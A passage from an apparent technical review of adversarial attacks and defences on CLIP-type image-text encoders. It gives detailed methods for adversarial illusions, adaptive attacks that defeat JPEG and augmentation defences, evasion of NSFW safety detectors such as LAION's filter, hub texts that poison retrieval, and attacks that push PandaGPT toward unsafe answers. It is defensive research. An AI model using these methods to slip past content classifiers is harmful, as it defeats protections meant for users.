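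Liu and colleagues name some likely weaknesses, such as strongly warped or low-contrast text, and text that acts through heads the method did not select. They did attack their own selection procedure. When the pictures used for scoring all contained words from a set of five, the clarity score's ranking of heads in ViT-H no longer correlated with the heads' actual effect. The shared words had made CLIP's embeddings of those pictures similar, so features for writing looked like features for objects. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without language, avoided the problem. Because the developer chooses the scoring pictures, this is more a warning about careless data selection than a practical attack.

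Changing the word or the typeface is unlikely to get an attack past a defense that removes these heads. In ViT-B, scrambled characters produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words, with a rank correlation of 0.98, so the heads respond to how writing looks rather than what it means. This suggests that an attack could avoid the defense by using something that doesn't look like writing. Multimodal neurons also respond to drawings and symbols, so a logo without letters might still change a picture's label.

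## Small optimised changes to images and text

An adversarial perturbation is often invisible, unlike a typographic attack, and it gives the attacker much finer control over where the embedding goes. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) moved the embeddings of photographs almost onto those of unrelated sentences. They call such a picture an adversarial illusion because people see one thing in it and the model responds to another.

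### Moving a picture onto a sentence

The attacker takes a picture $x$ and a target text $y$ and looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\Big[1-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(y)\big)\Big]\qquad\text{with } |\delta_i|\le\epsilon \text{ for every colour value } i,$$

where $f$ is the image encoder and $g$ the text encoder. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 16/255, a common choice in this field, lets each value change by at most 16 levels. The search method is projected gradient descent. Each step computes how the similarity responds to a slight change in every colour value, moves all the values in the direction that helps, and cuts back any change that exceeds the bound.

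Zhang and colleagues tried this on ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two models that extend CLIP's shared space to sound (ImageBind also covers thermal images). They assigned each of 100 ImageNet photographs a random target label and counted a success when zero-shot classification returned that label. Each cell in the table below shows the share of photographs classified as their target label, then the average cosine similarity between photograph and target label.

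| Label and permitted change | ImageBind | AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, no change | 67%, 0.29 | 27%, 0.14 |
| Target label, no change | 0%, 0.09 | 1%, 0.07 |
| Target label, 1 level | 93%, 0.57 | 90%, 0.36 |
| Target label, 4 levels | 100%, 0.87 | 100%, 0.65 |
| Target label, 16 levels | 100%, 0.96 | 100%, 0.78 |

Changing each colour value in a photograph by a single level was enough to bring it about twice as close to a wrong label as photographs normally are to the right one. Such small changes add up because there are so many of them. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size, has 150,528 colour values, so the rise in similarity from 0.09 to 0.57 in ImageBind averages about three millionths per value. Random one-level changes would mostly cancel out, but the attacker chooses changes that all move the picture closer to the wrong label.

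At a similarity of 0.96, a picture's embedding has crossed the modality gap and lies among the text embeddings, where those of ordinary photographs are never found. An operator could check for this, but an attack can succeed at a much lower similarity. In another test, which used only the encoder's outputs, the illusions fooled the classifier 98% of the time, even though their average similarity in ImageBind was 0.26, slightly below that of a photograph and its own label.

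### Why one change misleads many systems

The attack's objective uses only the embedding, with no classifier, generator or chat assistant. The attack can still affect these systems when they are built on a shared embedding, because they first compute $e=f(x)$ and then derive their output from $e$ alone. If a picture of a dog has nearly the same $e$ as the phrase "a classical concert", the later stage has almost no information to tell them apart. The same is true of a sparse autoencoder used to monitor the embedding.

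Zhang and colleagues passed their illusions to BindDiffusion, which generates pictures from ImageBind embeddings. An independent classifier gave the attacker's target label to 64% of the generated pictures, but gave the correct label to only 42% of the pictures generated from unaltered photographs. The illusions themselves had little effect on the classifier, which labelled 77% of them correctly, compared with 85% of the originals.

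They also aligned thermal images of street scenes with the sentence "A criminal with a gun" and asked PandaGPT, a chat assistant built on ImageBind, what was in them. About two thirds of its answers described something unsafe, compared with none for the original images. ImageBind's training included no pairs of thermal images and text and linked the two only through ordinary photographs, but the attacker could exploit this indirect link too.

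### Attacks on encoders the attacker cannot inspect

The attacks so far require the encoder's weights. An attacker without them can optimise on a public model and hope that the result transfers. With a bound of 16 levels, illusions made on a vision transformer from OpenCLIP, a family of public CLIP models, fooled ImageBind 100% of the time but AudioCLIP only 1%. Illusions made on OpenCLIP's ResNet-50 fooled ImageBind 0% of the time and AudioCLIP 88%. This fits the models' origins, since ImageBind was developed from a CLIP transformer and AudioCLIP from a CLIP ResNet. Optimising one change against both OpenCLIP models fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and AudioCLIP 90%. However, the AudioCLIP figures are for a partly trained version that is still close to CLIP, and illusions did not transfer to the fully trained version.

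A rotation can map one contrastive model's embeddings onto another's, but it contains no information about which pixel patterns produce those embeddings. These patterns seem to depend on the architecture.

An attacker can also query the encoder, trying random changes and keeping those that help. Zhang and colleagues did this with Titan, a commercial embedding model whose internals Amazon does not publish, and got the target label for 30% of pictures. When they started from illusions made on public models, the rate rose to 42%, at a cost of about a dollar per picture. They tested only 50 pictures, so both percentages are rough.

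Some simple defences work much less well once the attacker adapts. Compressing each picture as a JPEG before encoding it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% for ImageBind and to 27% for AudioCLIP. Zhang and colleagues then included a differentiable approximation of JPEG compression in the optimisation, and the success rates rose to 88% and 94% respectively. Another defence compares a picture's embedding with those of slightly blurred, flipped or recoloured copies. In ImageBind, the average similarity was 0.88 for ordinary photographs and 0.37 for the first illusions. The illusions built to survive JPEG compression reached 0.78, too close to the normal range for a threshold to separate them reliably.

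### Training the image encoder to resist

Adversarial fine-tuning is a more lasting defence. During training, it searches for the worst change to an image within the bound, then updates the image encoder's weights to do better on the changed image. Mao and colleagues applied it to CLIP in 2023 with TeCoA, and Schlarmann and colleagues followed in 2024 with FARE. The two methods use different training objectives.

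TeCoA keeps the text encoder fixed. If $t_k$ is the text embedding of ImageNet class $k$ and $c$ is the correct class, its loss for a picture is

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\;-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x+\delta),t_c)\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big(\cos(f(x+\delta),t_k)\big)}.$$

FARE uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy $f_0$ of the original image encoder and trains the new one to give the altered picture the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean picture:

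$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\;\|f_0(x)-f(x+\delta)\|^2.$$

TeCoA's loss depends on a picture only through its similarities to the thousand ImageNet captions. Training can therefore lower the loss while changing the picture's similarity to any other text, including the description of a concept that someone wants to detect. FARE keeps the whole embedding close to its original position, so systems built on the original CLIP can use the new encoder without retraining.

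*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) reports how FARE affects accuracy on ImageNet. With CLIP's ViT-L/14, accuracy on clean photographs fell from 76.4% to 74.7%, while accuracy under attacks of up to two levels rose from zero to 47.6%. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 points with a larger model, ViT-H/14, and by 4.0 points with ViT-g/14, perhaps because ViT-g/14 was trained with smaller batches. These losses are modest, whereas Zhang and colleagues had expected adversarial training to damage multimodal embeddings considerably. The protection is also modest, since attacks of up to two levels still succeed on more than a third of the photographs that the ViT-L/14 model gets right.

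*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on unsafe images. The detector labels a picture by finding the most similar of 1,500 reference pictures, which are safe, pornographic or in a buffer class between the two. The attacker knows the image encoder but not the reference pictures, and can change colour values by up to eight levels, twice the limit used in training. The table gives the percentage of pictures that the detector labels correctly.

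| Image encoder (ConvNeXt-B) | Safe, clean | Unsafe, clean | Unsafe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 89.4% | 91.6% | 4.2% |
| TeCoA | 74.2% | 79.0% | 70.4% |
| FARE | 88.6% | 92.2% | 75.0% |

TeCoA's extra loss of 12 to 15 points on clean pictures is what one would expect from a method that protects only the ImageNet classes. Both studies share authors with FARE, so neither is an independent comparison.

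Croce and colleagues also attacked the detector that LAION used to filter its public collection of captioned images, a small classifier on top of CLIP embeddings. It recognised 99.6% of unsafe pictures without an attack, 28.2% when the attacker knew the CLIP model but not the classifier, and none when the attacker knew both. Combining it with the FARE detector, so that a picture was flagged if either one flagged it, kept detection at 91.0% when the attacker knew only the CLIP model. But the combination wrongly flagged about one in ten unaltered safe pictures, and attacks that made safe pictures look unsafe succeeded nine times out of ten.

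### Training the text encoder to resist

Attackers can also alter prompts and search queries, and a robust image encoder doesn't protect against this. LEAF, a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, applies FARE's idea to text. It trains the text encoder to give a sentence with a changed character the same embedding that the original encoder gave the unchanged sentence.

Text has no gradient to follow from one character to another, so LEAF searches by trial. It picks 50 random positions in a sentence, tries a space at each, and keeps the position where the space moves the embedding furthest. Then it tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest, for a total of 100 trials per sentence, whatever its length. Attacking one batch takes about 3 seconds, compared with 15 for the faster version of the best previous method, and the encoder trained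 on LEAF's attacks is almost as robust as one trained with that method.

The search also rejects any change that creates a new English word. Otherwise training would push "cat" and "bat" towards the same embedding, although they name different animals. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues dropped this rule, ImageNet accuracy fell to 65.5%.

The next table shows the ViT-L/14 model with each combination of encoders. The AG-News task is to sort news items by topic, and the attacker may change one character per item.

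| Robust encoders | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | AG-News, clean | AG-News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image only (FARE) | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text only (LEAF) | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Making the image encoder robust does not make the text encoder robust, or vice versa, because the weakness comes from how each encoder processes its raw input, and the two encoders share no weights.

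LEAF also helps in image search. In a test on COCO, the attacker changed two characters of each query to push it towards an unrelated sentence. The share of queries that ranked the right photograph first fell from 49.1% to 30.7% with the ordinary ViT-L/14, and from 48.7% to 40.2% with the LEAF version. With LEAF, the largest model, ViT-g/14, gained about 11 points under the same attack but lost nearly 5 on clean queries.

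These figures cover typing errors more than rewording. Abad Rocamora and colleagues left out attacks that replace whole words, since these often change the meaning, and did not test attacks that alter an image and a text together.

### What the embeddings of robust encoders reveal

Adversarial training also makes it easier to recover an input from its embedding. Abad Rocamora and colleagues took the embeddings of 100 COCO captions and searched for text that reproduced them, starting from random tokens. With ViT-L/14, the search recovered 34.4% of the original words from the ordinary encoder and 46.4% from the robust one. For the two larger models, the robust encoders raised recovery by 11 and 15.5 percentage points. The word order was mostly wrong in all cases.

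The robust embeddings do not necessarily contain more information about the caption. The search also reached a higher cosine similarity with the target embedding when it used the robust ViT-L/14 (0.95 instead of 0.89), so part of the gain may come from gradients that guide the search better.

Croce and colleagues did a similar experiment with pictures. They started with a noisy grey image and adjusted its pixels to match the embedding of a text, using essentially the same optimisation as an adversarial illusion. With ordinary CLIP, the result was mostly noise, so an image can score highly for a concept in that model without containing anything a person would associate with it. With the robust encoders, recognisable features of what the text described appeared, including those of famous people and paintings. This suggests that the easiest way to reach a high score in a robust encoder is to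 add visible features of the concept.

The evidence is example images rather than measurements, and it doesn't show that ordinary CLIP lacks these concepts. When Croce and colleagues used an earlier technique that optimises many altered copies of an image at once, ordinary CLIP also produced meaningful pictures, though worse ones. Adversarial training probably removes shortcuts to concepts the model already had.

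A comparison with human judgement gives firmer support. For the NIGHTS dataset, people judged which of two pictures was more similar to a third. The ordinary ConvNeXt-B model's choices matched theirs 87.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the FARE version and 92.3% for the TeCoA version. The other architectures also improved. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that are meaningless to people, which makes the embedding depend more on meaningful ones.

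### Photographs that are hard without any attack

Robust encoders did not cope better with difficult photographs in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Chengyu, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that they do not rely on better features in general. The paper tested four FARE and two TeCoA models alongside ordinary CLIP and other encoders. One test was ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unmodified photographs chosen because standard classifiers get them wrong, although people recognise about 90% of them. Another was RTA-100, the photographs with misleading words.

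The robust models scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, both below ordinary CLIP. These scores compare families of models, not the same model before and after fine-tuning, so differences in size or training settings may explain part of the gap. SigLIP2, which had no adversarial training, did best in nearly every test. Chengyu and colleagues think its more varied training data may be the reason.

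The result on written words is not surprising, because FARE and TeCoA train against faint changes spread over the whole picture, while a handwritten note changes a small area completely. Heatmaps of the regions that influenced the label were smoother for the robust models but still shifted towards the text. The loss on ImageNet-A is harder to explain. Adversarial training makes an encoder less sensitive to certain fine details, and some of these may be useful when the object is small or the scene is cluttered.

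A third test used pictures of animals generated from prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". A genetic algorithm had selected the prompts for causing misclassification. The pictures combined ordinary concepts in unusual ways and contained no hidden pixel changes, but ordinary CLIP labelled only 38.25% of them correctly.

### One text that matches almost any picture

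An attacker who can add new text to a system, instead of altering someone else's, has no reason to change only one or two characters. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026, *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*) looked for a single text that would score well with as many pictures as possible. They call it a hub text, after the "hubs" that high-dimensional spaces tend to contain, which are points close to many unrelated points.

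The ideal embedding for such a text has a simple formula. For a vector $v$ of length one and $N$ normalised picture embeddings $x_i$, the average cosine similarity is

$$\frac1N\sum_i v\cdot x_i = v\cdot\bar x,$$

which is largest when $v$ points in the same direction as the mean picture embedding $\bar x$. The hard part is finding words that the text encoder maps there. Deguchi and colleagues trained a language model to turn embeddings back into text and used it to produce 4,096 candidates. They took the best one and replaced its tokens one at a time wherever this raised the average score. For one CLIP model, this took about three and a half hours on eight graphics cards. The method needs only the encoder's outputs, so it would also work on a model with hidden weights.

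For each of ten CLIP-type models, Deguchi and colleagues found a single text that had higher cosine similarity to many COCO photographs than their human-written captions did. The share of photographs for which this was true ranged from 52% to 90% across the models. The text for CLIP's ViT-B/32 begins "today color photo" and continues with fragments of words. Its average similarity to the photographs was 0.34, compared with 0.30 for the human captions, and it scored higher than the human caption for 78.6% of them. On nocaps, which includes many objects missing from the COCO photographs used in the search, the texts scored higher for 35% to 71% of images.

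The modality gap probably makes the hub text's high scores possible, because it leaves even the correct caption only moderately similar to its picture. During the search, the hub text's embedding moved out of the cluster of text embeddings and towards the centre of the image embeddings. It scores well by matching what all pictures have in common, without needing to match anything specific to one picture.

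Adding the hub text once to a collection of COCO captions cut the share of pictures for which ViT-B/32 ranked a correct caption first from 50.5% to 44.2%. For the worst-affected model, one of the most accurate of the ten, the share fell from 70.4% to 41.1%. Adding a random caption instead made no difference for ViT-B/32. Adding 1,000 copies of the hub text cut the share of correct captions that appeared in the top thousand results from 99.0% to 52.2%.

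Pictures can also be hubs, and they are easier to make than text hubs because pixels can change gradually. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) describes one altered picture that became the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 text queries. The most common natural hub was the top result for only 102. In ImageBind, a picture aligned with the centre of the queries averaged a similarity of 0.39 with those queries, compared with 0.31 between real pictures and their captions.

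Hub texts are gibberish, so a language model could filter many of them out, though it might also reject captions full of technical terms. Another remedy would be to lower each text's score by its average similarity to a reference set of pictures, which would cancel most of the hub's advantage. FARE and LEAF train models to keep an input's embedding stable when the input changes slightly. This addresses a different threat, because a hub text causes harm without changing any other input.

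## Retraining CLIP to ignore unsafe content

Adversarial fine-tuning trains an encoder to give an input the same embedding after a tiny change. Safe-CLIP applies a similar idea to changes in meaning, training the encoder to give a caption that describes violence or nudity the embedding of a harmless caption for a similar scene. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues introduced Safe-CLIP in *Removing NSFW Concepts from Vision-and-Language Models for Text-to-Image Retrieval and Generation* (2023; NSFW means "not safe for work"), where they retrained only CLIP's text encoder. The version they published in 2024 retrains the image encoder too.

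### Pairs of safe and unsafe examples

The training requires examples of the same scene with and without unsafe content. Poppi and colleagues built a dataset of such examples, ViSU, from COCO captions. They fine-tuned a language model on 100 hand-checked pairs to rewrite harmless captions as unsafe ones. They then trained it further to favour rewrites that GPT-3.5 judged unsafe and that stayed close to the original caption in CLIP's text space. The rewrites cover 20 categories, including violence, nudity, drug use and theft. The 2023 training set has 165,000 caption pairs, each with the safe caption's COCO photograph. The 2024 version adds a picture for each unsafe caption, generated by a diffusion model.

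The pairs are noisy. GPT-3.5 classed only 79.1% of the unsafe captions as unsafe, and some rewrites have little to do with the original scene. For example, *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair that matches a caption from the theft category, set in a grocery store, with a safe caption about a snowboarder.

### What each loss trains

Let $T$ and $I$ be the text and image encoders in training, and $T_0$ and $I_0$ frozen copies of the originals. Example $i$ has a safe caption $t_i$, a safe photograph $v_i$, an unsafe caption $t_i^*$ and an unsafe picture $v_i^*$. Two redirection losses train the text encoder on unsafe captions. The first is contrastive:

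$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(T(t_i^*),I_0(v_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\cos(T(t_i^*),I_0(v_j))/\tau\big)}.$$

It treats the safe photograph as the right match for the unsafe caption and every other photograph in the batch as a wrong one. (The full loss adds the same term in the other direction, from photographs to captions.) The second loss pulls the unsafe caption straight towards the original embedding of the safe caption:

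$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(T(t_i^*),T_0(t_i)\big).$$

These two losses alone would damage the encoder's handling of ordinary text. Two preservation losses therefore use the same formulas with the safe caption $t_i$ in place of $t_i^*$. The 2024 version adds four corresponding losses for the image encoder.

| Encoder in training | Input | Contrastive loss pulls it towards | Cosine loss pulls it towards |
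|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Unsafe caption | Safe photograph | Safe caption |
| Text | Safe caption | Its photograph | Its own original embedding |
| Image | Unsafe picture | Safe caption | Safe photograph |
| Image | Safe photograph | Its caption | Its own original embedding |

As Yousaf and colleagues write these losses, every target comes from a frozen encoder. Neither encoder's training depends on changes to the other, so a developer can use either one alone.

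### Searching for images with a retrained text encoder

In 2023, Poppi and colleagues tested how retraining only the text encoder affects image search, using 5,000 unsafe captions as queries. They searched a collection containing the matching safe photographs and 5,000 generated pictures, about 80% of which automatic detectors had flagged as unsafe. A search succeeded if the safe photograph matching the caption ranked first. The middle column gives results for safe captions used to search safe photographs only.

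| Losses used (ViT-L/14) | Safe caption finds its photograph | Unsafe caption finds the safe photograph |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 36.8% | 7.0% |
| Preservation only | 48.8% | 8.5% |
| Contrastive only | 47.5% | 15.7% |
| All four | 47.2% | 17.7% |

Training on safe captions alone hardly changed how the encoder handled unsafe ones. The contrastive losses produced most of the improvement, although they never compare an unsafe caption with a safe one. The 17.7% success rate looks low partly because the test counts any harmless photograph other than the correct one as a failure.

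In a second test, Poppi and colleagues mixed 1,000 real unsafe pictures with 10,000 pictures from the LAION collection and searched the mix with unsafe captions. With the original CLIP, the top result was unsafe for 48% to 57% of queries, depending on where the unsafe pictures came from. With the retrained text encoder, it was unsafe for 11% to 15%, only slightly more than the 9% expected from picking at random.

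Like projection, the retraining left the image embeddings unchanged, so a search starting from an unsafe image would return the same results as before.

### Using one encoder at a time

Image generators that use only CLIP's text encoder and chat assistants that use only its image encoder test the two halves of Safe-CLIP separately.

Poppi and colleagues put the 2023 text encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.4 without retraining the generator. On unsafe ViSU captions, the share of pictures that detectors flagged fell from 26.2% to 5.3%. On I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts written by users of image generators, it fell only from 35.7% to 21.9%. ViSU is an easy test because the same language model wrote its test captions and the training captions. I2P prompts often lead to unsafe pictures without being openly unsafe, and GPT-3.5 classed just 13.9% of them as unsafe. They therefore contain less of the unsafe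 wording that the encoder was trained to redirect. The reduction was larger, from 37.1% to 16.1%, when Yousaf and colleagues retrained Safe-CLIP themselves.

(A comparison with ESD, a method that edits the generator instead, lists 12.5% for Safe-CLIP on I2P. That figure matches the result for Safe-CLIP combined with a second defence, Safe Latent Diffusion. Safe-CLIP's own 21.9% is still better than ESD's 30.1%.)

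Combining defences doesn't always help. Safe Latent Diffusion steers the generator away from unsafe concepts as it produces an image. With the strongest setting of this method, the rate of unsafe images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 on I2P was 12.4%, and adding the 2024 text encoder raised it to 16.6%.

Poppi and colleagues tested the image encoder in LLaVA 1.5 by asking the assistant about real unsafe pictures. On a set of nude pictures, the smaller model's share of unsafe answers fell from 69.2% to 15.1%. The assistant also got worse at ordinary tasks. Its accuracy on POPE, which tests whether an assistant reports objects that are not in the picture, fell from 87.0% to 82.8%.

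The image encoder in the LLaVA result was itself trained on unsafe images, which changed its weights directly, although captions helped define its targets. The result therefore doesn't show that retraining on text makes an image encoder safer. The text-only model of 2023 is a cleaner test of cross-modal transfer because its retraining affected images only through their comparison with text.

### The cost in zero-shot accuracy

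After retraining, safe captions found their photographs more often, but CLIP became less accurate at zero-shot classification. The captions and photographs in the search test came from COCO, like the training data, whereas Yousaf and colleagues tested classification on 11 datasets, including ImageNet and several of its variants, pets, cars and textures. Average accuracy was 74.3% for the original CLIP and 52.2% for Safe-CLIP, which they had retrained in their own setup. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, accuracy fell from 77.7% to 43.6%, although flowers are unrelated to the 20 unsafe categories.

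Part of the drop in accuracy comes from fine-tuning on one narrow kind of data. When Yousaf and colleagues trained CLIP on ViSU's safe examples with only the preservation losses, average accuracy fell to 67.3%. The narrow data therefore accounts for about 7 of the 22 points, and the redirection losses presumably account for the other 15.

Yousaf and colleagues attribute the damage to the fixed partner that Safe-CLIP gives each unsafe input. In their main example, an unsafe caption from the weapons category mentions a child and a table. Its partner in ViSU is a caption about a cake next to fruit, even though the dataset also contains one about a child sitting at a table with food. Training moves the unsafe caption's embedding towards that of the cake caption, which requires a larger change to the encoder than moving it towards that of the caption about the child.

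The contrastive loss makes this worse, because it treats every photograph in the batch except the caption's partner as a wrong match. Suppose the unsafe caption has a similarity of 0.15 to its partner, the cake photograph, and 0.22 to another photograph in the batch, of the child at the table. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the scaled scores are 15 and 22. The cake photograph gets a probability of only 0.0009, for a loss of 7.0, and training then pushes the caption away from the photograph of the child, which suits it better. Many such corrections could distort how the encoder represents children, tables and food as well as weapons.

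### Redirecting to the nearest safe alternative

SafeR-CLIP makes three changes to Safe-CLIP's training. Its contrastive redirection loss has a single wrong answer, the unsafe counterpart in the other modality. For the text encoder, this loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Big(1+\exp\big[\cos(T(t_i^*),I_0(v_i^*))-\cos(T(t_i^*),I_0(\hat v_i))\big]\Big),$$

where $\hat v_i$ is the photograph chosen as the safe target. If an unsafe caption has a similarity of 0.30 to the unsafe picture and 0.20 to the safe one, its loss is 0.74. Swapping the two similarities lowers the loss to 0.64. Other safe photographs don't enter the formula, so it never pushes the caption away from them.

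The method also replaces the fixed partner. Before training, it uses the original text encoder to compare each unsafe caption with every safe caption in the dataset and picks the most similar one. That caption and its photograph become the targets $\hat t_i$ and $\hat v_i$ for all the redirection losses, so caption similarity also determines the targets for unsafe pictures.

The last change is to start training with the easiest pairs. The first epoch (one pass through the data) uses only pairs whose captions are already similar, the second adds pairs of medium difficulty, and the remaining seven use all the pairs.

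Yousaf and colleagues also built a new benchmark, NSFWCaps, because ViSU's mismatched pairs make failures hard to interpret. To test the models beyond COCO's objects, they took captions from nocaps and had a language model add an unsafe detail to each while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. After generating pictures and filtering, they kept 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe captions, with a picture for each caption. The average similarity between paired captions, measured with a separate model, is 0.81, compared with 0.62 in ViSU.

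In the next table, the first column is average accuracy on the 11 classification datasets. The other columns give the share of unsafe queries for which the matching safe item ranked first.

| | Zero-shot accuracy | ViSU, unsafe caption | ViSU, unsafe picture | NSFWCaps, unsafe caption | NSFWCaps, unsafe picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.3% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 7.9% |
| Safe examples only | 67.3% | 2.0% | 6.6% | 4.6% | 13.1% |
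| Safe-CLIP | 52.2% | 14.5% | 23.8% | 35.4% | 47.1% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2% | 27.9% | 24.6% | 79.5% | 72.3% |

SafeR-CLIP's reported gain of "up to 8.0%" in zero-shot accuracy is 8.0 percentage points over Safe-CLIP. That recovers about half of the accuracy lost to redirection and leaves the model 14 points below the original CLIP. SigLIP showed a similar pattern, with accuracy falling from 83.8% to 71.3% under Safe-CLIP's training and to 76.6% under SafeR-CLIP's. In Stable Diffusion, the two methods were about equally safe on I2P, at 16.1% and 16.0%.

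The large gains on NSFWCaps call for some caution because the benchmark comes from the same group as the method, and its unsafe captions are light edits of safe ones, which suits a method that trains on close pairs. Every model also scores higher on NSFWCaps because the benchmark has fewer items to search through. On ViSU, SafeR-CLIP nearly doubled the success rate for unsafe captions but barely improved it for unsafe pictures.

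Adding the changes one at a time raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% with the new contrastive loss, to 58.6% with the nearest safe targets, and to 60.2% with the order of training. The new loss also produced all of the improvement for unsafe captions on ViSU. Poorly matched safe targets therefore seem to matter less than wrongly treating good alternatives as mistakes. This is uncertain, though, because the new loss has no temperature, which makes its pull much gentler than that of the preservation losses, which still divide by a temperature. The gentler pull may have saved some accuracy by itself.

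### Redirecting a concept and removing it

Redirection changes where an unsafe input is embedded, whereas removal would leave no information about the unsafe content to recover from the embedding or earlier layers. Both methods apply their losses only to the final embedding, so an encoder could satisfy them by detecting unsafe content in its middle layers and discarding that information near the end. Poppi and colleagues note that their method would not work on a model that had never learned about unsafe content, so they advise against removing all such content from the training data.

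Even the final embedding may retain some information about the unsafe content. If redirection brings an unsafe caption's unit-length embedding to a cosine similarity of 0.9 with its safe target, the embedding still has a component of length 0.44 orthogonal to that target. If this component were similar across many unsafe captions, a linear probe could use it to detect them.

Filtering the training data is no reliable route to removal either. Yousaf and colleagues tested a CLIP model trained on data from which others had filtered unsafe content. When they searched among real pictures with unsafe captions, its top result was unsafe 89% to 94% of the time, compared with 97% to nearly 100% for the original CLIP. Safe-CLIP reduced this to between 27% and 43%, and SafeR-CLIP to between 17% and 37%. The filter may have missed a good deal, or the model may have pieced the concepts together from harmless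 examples. (These rates are much higher than in Poppi and colleagues' similar test, so the details of the setup evidently matter.)

There is little evidence on how well either model would resist an attack. The two papers report no tests with linear probes for unsafe content, optimised prompts or images, or relearning attacks to bring the content back. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, finds that most safety methods for image generators likewise deal with openly malicious prompts and neglect adversarial ones. The weaker results on I2P suggest that adversarial prompts could succeed, since the I2P prompts get past the text encoder without being optimised to do so.

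Poppi and colleagues argue that their approach is safer than a filter because a user can't switch it off by editing the program's code. This holds for a service that keeps the model on its own servers, but anyone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own computer can download the original CLIP text encoder and put it back.

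## Making CLIP forget a class and bringing the class back

Safe-CLIP moves each unsafe input towards a harmless counterpart. Most methods for unlearning a single class or person instead start from two sets of captioned pictures. The forget set contains what the model should lose, such as photographs of apples captioned "apple", and the retain set represents everything it should keep. After unlearning, the model should no longer match the forget set's pictures with their captions, and it should treat all other inputs as before. The retain set can only be a sample, because CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs that OpenAI has not released.

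### Why gradient ascent breaks CLIP

Training lowers the loss on matching pairs, so the simplest way to make CLIP forget some of them is gradient ascent, which changes the weights in the direction that raises their loss. *CLIPErase* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the classes to be forgotten fell from 86.08% to 4.43%, but accuracy on the other classes also fell, from 72.85% to 5.22%.

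The shape of the contrastive loss helps to explain the damage. If the model gives the right caption a probability of $p$, the loss $L$ changes with the similarity $s$ between the picture and that caption at a rate of

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}=-\frac{1-p}{\tau}.$$

In normal training, this rate shrinks towards zero as the model gets the pair right, so the weights settle, but in gradient ascent it grows as the model gets the pair wrong. In the made-up batch from the first section, with a temperature of 0.01, the dog picture's own caption had a probability of 0.998, so the rate has a size of 0.2. For the wolf picture, whose caption had a probability of 0.047, it is 95. Each step of forgetting therefore makes the next one stronger, and these steps change weights that the model also uses for every other class.

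### The three terms of CLIPErase

Yang and colleagues' own method, CLIPErase, trains both encoders on a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}+3\,\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}+3\,\mathcal L_{\text{consistency}}.$$

- The forgetting term is the average dot product between matching pictures and captions in the forget set. Its slope with respect to the similarity is constant, so the push does not grow as forgetting proceeds.
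- The retention term is the usual contrastive loss on the retain set.
- The consistency term turns each retain-set embedding into a probability distribution and penalises any difference between the original model's version and the new one. It treats pictures and captions separately.

These are the results for zero-shot classification on CIFAR-100.

| Method | Forgotten classes | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
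| Original CLIP | 86.08% | 72.85% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.43% | 5.22% |
| Gradient ascent plus training on the retain set | 0.00% | 89.96% |
| CLIPErase | 0.00% | 90.99% |

Training on the retain set accounts for most of the difference, and CLIPErase adds only about one point. Accuracy on the other classes also ends 18 points above the original model's, which can't be a sign of good preservation. The model was trained for up to 20 passes to classify CIFAR-100 pictures, and this ordinary fine-tuning could hide damage to anything CIFAR-100 doesn't contain.

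The contribution of each term is hard to interpret for the same reason. With the forgetting term alone, accuracy was 18.57% on the forgotten classes and 64.12% on the others. Adding the retention term changed these figures to 9.40% and 73.14%, and adding the consistency term changed them to 0% and 90.80%. Oddly, the consistency term rewards closeness to the original model but raised accuracy far above that model's 72.85%.

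Other tests show more clearly that the method also harms performance on what the model should retain. On Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, Yang and colleagues removed all pairs that mention a chosen concept. The share of forgotten captions for which the model ranked the matching photograph first fell from 28.61% to 3.37%, but the share for the remaining captions also fell, from 22.76% to 17.71%. They also applied the method to BLIP, another image-text model. Its accuracy on the retained CIFAR-100 classes was already 97.07%, leaving little room for fine-tuning to improve it, and dropped to 83.12%.

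CLIPErase's forgetting term measures only how well pictures match their captions. A plot of the embeddings after CLIPErase removed "apple" shows that the apple pictures and the word moved apart. If the pictures are still close together, a linear probe could pick them out as easily as before.

### SLUG: one layer and one step

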